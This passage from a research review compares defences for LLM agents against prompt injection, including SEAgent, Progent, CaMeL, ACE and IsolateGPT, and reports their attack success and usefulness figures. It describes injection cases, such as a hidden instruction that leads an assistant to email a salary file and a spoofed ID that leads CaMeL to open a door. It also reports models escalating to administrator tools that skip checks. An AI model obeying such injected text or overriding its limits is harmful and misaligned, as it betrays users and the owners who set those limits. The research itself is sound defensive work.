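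Sometimes the request alone doesn't determine T_q. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The assistant has to read the email to find out which tools it needs, which exposes it to text the user didn't write. The minimal set may also not be unique, since many different Python programs compute the same average.

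The definition also fails when the user is the attacker, as with the guest who asks for the door to be opened. The limit then has to come from what the owner allows each user to do. Ji and colleagues deal with malicious users by keeping each user's conversations and memory separate, so a guest's text can't enter the owner's session. They didn't test this separation, and it doesn't restrict what guests ask for in their own sessions.

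They also assume that all tools come from a trusted source. This assumption doesn't cover accidents like the exposure of Semantic Kernel's download helper. Someone who writes rules for the tools they believe the assistant has may not write any for a tool exposed by accident.

### Rules checked at every call

SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, checks each tool call against written rules. It records the assistant's work as a graph in which arrows show where information has flowed. Every tool has five labels:

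- what it acts on (the local computer, an outside service or a physical device);
- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- how much harm it could do;
- whether its output is private;
- whether its output may contain hostile text.

A rule in SEAgent describes a path through the graph and the labels that make the path dangerous. The main rule against indirect injection blocks a call if unfiltered text from an outside service has reached the assistant and the call would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

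In the example of the annual report, the cloud drive is an outside service, and the researchers' labelling instructions class sending email as moderately sensitive. If the drive's output counts as unfiltered, the rule stops the assistant from emailing the salary file to the attacker. It also stops the email to John, which follows the same path. A developer could add a more specific rule that allows email to the company's own addresses, but would have to foresee the need for it.

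On the sales page, the same rule might miss a hostile delivery note, because the orders are in a local file and the rule covers only outside services. LangChain's assistant also copies the first rows of the table straight into the prompt, so no tool call in the graph would show that they had been added.

Progent blocks any call its rules don't allow, and a language model writes most of the rules from the user's request. For the annual report, the rules might allow the assistant to read that one file and to send email only to John. Progent would then block the hostile email because its recipient isn't John. It returns an error message, and the assistant can continue with the original task.

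The request about Alice's email needs rules that change as the assistant works. At first, Progent allows only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model then proposes to allow the tools needed for this, and later restricts the Slack tool to the user's account.

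An attacker may try to influence these changes, so Progent checks each one with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones don't. If they do, somebody has to approve the change. Restricting Slack to one account therefore needs no approval, but adding the Slack tool does. If one of the user's recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose a rule that allows it, but the solver will flag the addition.

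Whoever approves the additions still has to distinguish Alice's instructions from the stranger's, and both arrive as text in an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead the system to loosen them. The solver prevents the rules from being loosened unnoticed, but it can't determine whether an addition is legitimate.

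### A plan made before the assistant reads anything

Another approach is to fix the sequence of tool calls before the model reads anything other than the user's request. In 2023 Willison proposed a pattern with two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 system, as a concrete version of this pattern.

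For the annual report, CaMeL's privileged model would write a short program that reads the file into a variable and sends the contents to John. The hidden instruction is part of the stored data, which the privileged model never reads, and the program has no step that opens the salary file. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks every call against its rules before running it. The programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some of Python's features make them hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes.

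An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change the values in it. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in their smart home, where the owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text to the message that presented the attacker's ID as the guest's, so CaMeL gave the attacker access.

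A stricter rule could refuse any ID that comes from a message, but it would also refuse the owner's legitimate request. The owner's intended call depended on information from an untrusted source, so no method could have worked out its arguments from the request alone. Somebody would have had to check the ID against a trusted record or ask the owner to confirm it.

*ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, separates planning from untrusted text even more strictly. The system withholds the list of installed apps from its planning model, because a malicious app could put instructions in its own description. The model writes its program with functions it makes up, such as a file reader and an email sender. A second step matches each of these functions to an installed app. It considers each pair of function and app separately, so one app's description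 can't make the system ignore a competing app.

Before the program runs, ACE checks where its data will go. Each piece of data has a set of labels, L(data), and each app has a set that it is cleared to receive, L(app). The program may pass the data to the app only if

L(data) ⊆ L(app)

Combined data carries the labels of all its sources. ACE rejects a program before it runs if the program would pass bank details labelled "financial" to an email app cleared only for "personal" data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee this protection, because Python's behavior is too complex.

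Planning first would protect the sales page from hostile delivery notes if the model wrote its Python from the question and the column names and never read the rows. It would not protect the page from a hostile employee, because the employee's message is the trusted request. Planning first also can't handle the request about Alice's email in a single run, because an ACE program can branch and loop but can't gain a new kind of tool after it starts. The assistant would have to show the user Alice's list and wait for a new request.

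### A separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) divides the assistant into a central hub and separate apps, each running in its own process with its own model and memory. The hub receives the user's request, decides which apps the request needs, and passes messages between them. The hub's message-passing code contains no language model, and an app can contact another app only through the hub and with the user's permission.

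To email the annual report, the email app asks the hub for a file from the cloud drive. The hub compares this with the plan it made from the user's request and shows the user a permission dialog. If the hidden instruction then takes over the email app's model, the app still can't open the salary file without asking the hub again, which gives the user another chance to refuse.

The dialog includes a warning if the request doesn't match the hub's plan. But according to Li and colleagues, IsolateGPT keeps only the plan's list of relevant apps and discards the details. The cloud drive is on that list, so the request for the salary file may look normal, and the user would have to notice the file's name to catch it. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay inside one app, so their design doesn't help the sales page, where the table and the interpreter belong to the same app.

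### How many attacks succeeded

Most of the published tests use three collections of prepared attacks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Ji and colleagues produced the figures for both SEAgent and IsolateGPT.

| System | Test | No defence | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent, extended | 7.2–80.0%, by type of attack | 0% |
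| IsolateGPT | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% |
| IsolateGPT | InjecAgent, hostile text in a database that the hub reads | 49.7–80.0% | 43.0–54.6% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ACE | InjecAgent | Not given | 0% |
| ACE | Agent Security Bench | Not given | 3 of 2,000 trials |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, or a filter that removes unneeded tools before the task begins.

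SEAgent scored perfectly partly because Ji and colleagues wrote four of its rules for the kinds of attack they then tested. None of those attacks targeted SEAgent itself. OpenAI's o1 proposed the tools' labels, and people corrected them. The model's labels closely matched people's overall but less so on sensitivity, where o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low and people rated it as moderate. Because SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, a mistake like that can let an attack through.

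Shi and colleagues tested Progent under more demanding conditions. To imitate a careless user, they automatically approved every addition to the rules, so the solver never stopped anything. The 1.0 per cent attack success rate therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules rather than what the formal guarantee adds. The rules GPT-4o wrote from the request alone, without later changes, reduced successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every addition, no attack succeeded.

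The evaluation of Progent also included three attacks on Progent itself, one of which used text that told the rule-writing model to allow every tool. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. The evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the assistant towards a different but genuine hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs.

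Li and colleagues count an attack on ACE as successful only if the attacker's app runs, so their score would miss an attack like the one on CaMeL, where the right tool ran with the wrong ID. In the three trials where the attacker's app ran, ACE had chosen it because its description suited the task, and Li and colleagues don't count these as violations. An attacker who knew the design would presumably write a description that suited the task. The prepared attacks weren't designed for ACE, and the three that Li and colleagues added were designed for IsolateGPT.

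In the original tests of IsolateGPT, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks. On a version without isolation, 20.2 per cent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 per cent led to a permission dialog, each with a warning. The success of those attacks then depended on the user's answer, and the experience with Claude Code gives reason to doubt that users would always refuse.

Outside researchers later found several weaknesses in IsolateGPT. Ji and colleagues put hostile text into a database that the hub's own model read, and the hub is not isolated from such text. Li and colleagues got one ride-hailing app to inflate a competitor's price, stop the assistant before it consulted the competitor, and keep the competitor out of the plan. IsolateGPT and CaMeL may look weaker than the newer systems partly because other researchers have had time to attack them.

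### The cost in useful work

Because a system that refused every call would score perfectly in the security table, Ji and colleagues also measured how often the assistant made the correct calls on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks. In the first version, they combined each conversation into a single request. In the second, they kept the original conversations and turned on SEAgent's memory, which selects earlier messages relevant to the new one.

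| Tools needed | Single request: no defence | Single request: IsolateGPT | Single request: SEAgent | Conversation: no defence | Conversation: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

Ji and colleagues report that IsolateGPT loses up to 34 per cent in task success, which matches the gap of 34 percentage points between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on tasks with two tools. On those tasks, IsolateGPT's success rate was 42 points lower than with no defence. It also wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of them as attacks and took about three times as long.

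Wu and colleagues had found no loss of function in their own tests. They used a smaller set of simpler tasks from LangChain, which may explain much of the difference. Each team also had an interest in the result, so a third-party comparison would be more convincing.

SEAgent's effect on performance is less clear than its developers suggest. They call the loss with memory turned on modest because the average fell only from 73.0 to 68.3 per cent, but on conversations that needed two tools, it fell by 24 points. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks in the single-request version, both because the assistant had consulted Wikipedia before making a medical appointment or recording health data.

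Ji and colleagues also measured security and useful work on different tasks. They give only attack results for AgentDojo, which includes email and cloud drives, where SEAgent's rules might block many legitimate requests like the one about the annual report. In a further test with several assistants working together, they turned the rules off.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept the assistant about as useful as before on both of their benchmarks. They consider CaMeL to have greater drawbacks because developers have to rebuild the assistant around it and it completes fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the drop in completed tasks comparatively modest.

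ACE used the expected app in 60 to 85 per cent of the InjecAgent cases, depending on the models. On LangChain's tasks, it got the right final result 95 to 100 per cent of the time with one tool, 80 per cent with 26 tools, and 67 to 86 per cent on questions about a database. Without results for an unprotected assistant, it's impossible to say how much of the shortfall ACE caused. A request cost between 1 and 55 cents and took 11 to 48 seconds. Requests with 26 tools cost the most, because ACE compares every invented function with every relevant app.

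### Stronger tools than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant escalates its privileges without an attacker. Ji and colleagues assume that it does so only when hostile text prompts it to. Each of the study's 544 scenarios had six simulated tools that could all complete the task. Three had only the rights the task needed, and three had broader ones, such as an administrator's power to skip the usual checks. The first call to each of the weaker tools failed with a temporary error, but a second attempt would work.

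In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, called an ordinary enrolment tool, which returned a message to retry because the service was briefly unavailable. The model then switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without checking any requirements. This call was outside the minimal set of tools for the request, even though no attack was involved.

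Six of the 11 models in the main test used a stronger tool too early in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 55.9 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Yang and colleagues count any use of a stronger tool before the model has tried all three weaker ones, so these rates mostly show how models react to errors and overstate how often a model would choose a stronger tool first. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool early in 53 scenarios. It chose that tool first in only five of them, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A person who had seen two tools fail might also try something else, but it would be better not to use an administrator's override.

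Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. Ministral-8B's rate fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This makes sense, because enrolling a student isn't a harmful request. Prompting models to prefer tools with fewer rights, and to retry those tools before choosing stronger ones, reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail.

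Training aimed at this behavior worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed the models about 2,000 examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, which scored the models as they practised. A model gained 1 point for finishing with only the weaker tools and lost 1 point for using a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. Qwen3-8B's rate dropped from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and its results on general tests hardly changed. But in both the practice tasks and the test, a weaker tool failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned to expect that pattern.

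A rate of 27 per cent is still too high for a developer to leave the choice to the model. SEAgent's rules wouldn't catch most of these cases, because the rules check for untrusted sources and these cases may not involve any. Progent could catch them, but a language model writes its rules and might allow a stronger tool for the same reasons an assistant would choose one. ACE commits to an app before any error occurs and is designed to prefer apps that need fewer rights.

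### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether a system can choose the right tools for each request, researchers would have to test all these designs on the same assistant, with the same model and tools. The tools should include email, files, a database and a Python interpreter. The test would need several hundred requests of three kinds:

- requests whose wording determines the calls, such as the one about the annual report;
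- requests whose calls depend on something the assistant has to read, such as Alice's list or the daughter's ID;
- requests that the user has no right to make, such as an employee's request for the server's password file.

Before the test, independent experts would record every acceptable set of calls for each request, given what the owner allows that user to do. These records would replace the oracle in the definition. Other people would write the rules and labels after seeing the tools but not the requests or attacks.

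Researchers would then run the requests with each design, with no defence, and with a fixed list of narrow tools. Some runs would have no attacker, but tools would sometimes fail. In others, attackers who knew the design would have several hundred attempts and see the result of each. Ordinary users would answer the permission dialogs without knowing which ones an attacker had caused.

For each design, the researchers would count how many legitimate requests the assistant completed, how often it made a call outside the experts' sets, how many questions it asked users, and how often users gave the wrong answer.

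The requests that matter most are those whose tool calls depend on something the assistant has to read. If a design completed nearly as many of these as the unprotected assistant did, and adaptive attackers almost never succeeded, developers could give a general assistant only the rights each request needs. If the design worked only when the request's wording determined the calls, a fixed list of narrow tools might do about as well for those requests, and a person would have to approve the rights for the rest.
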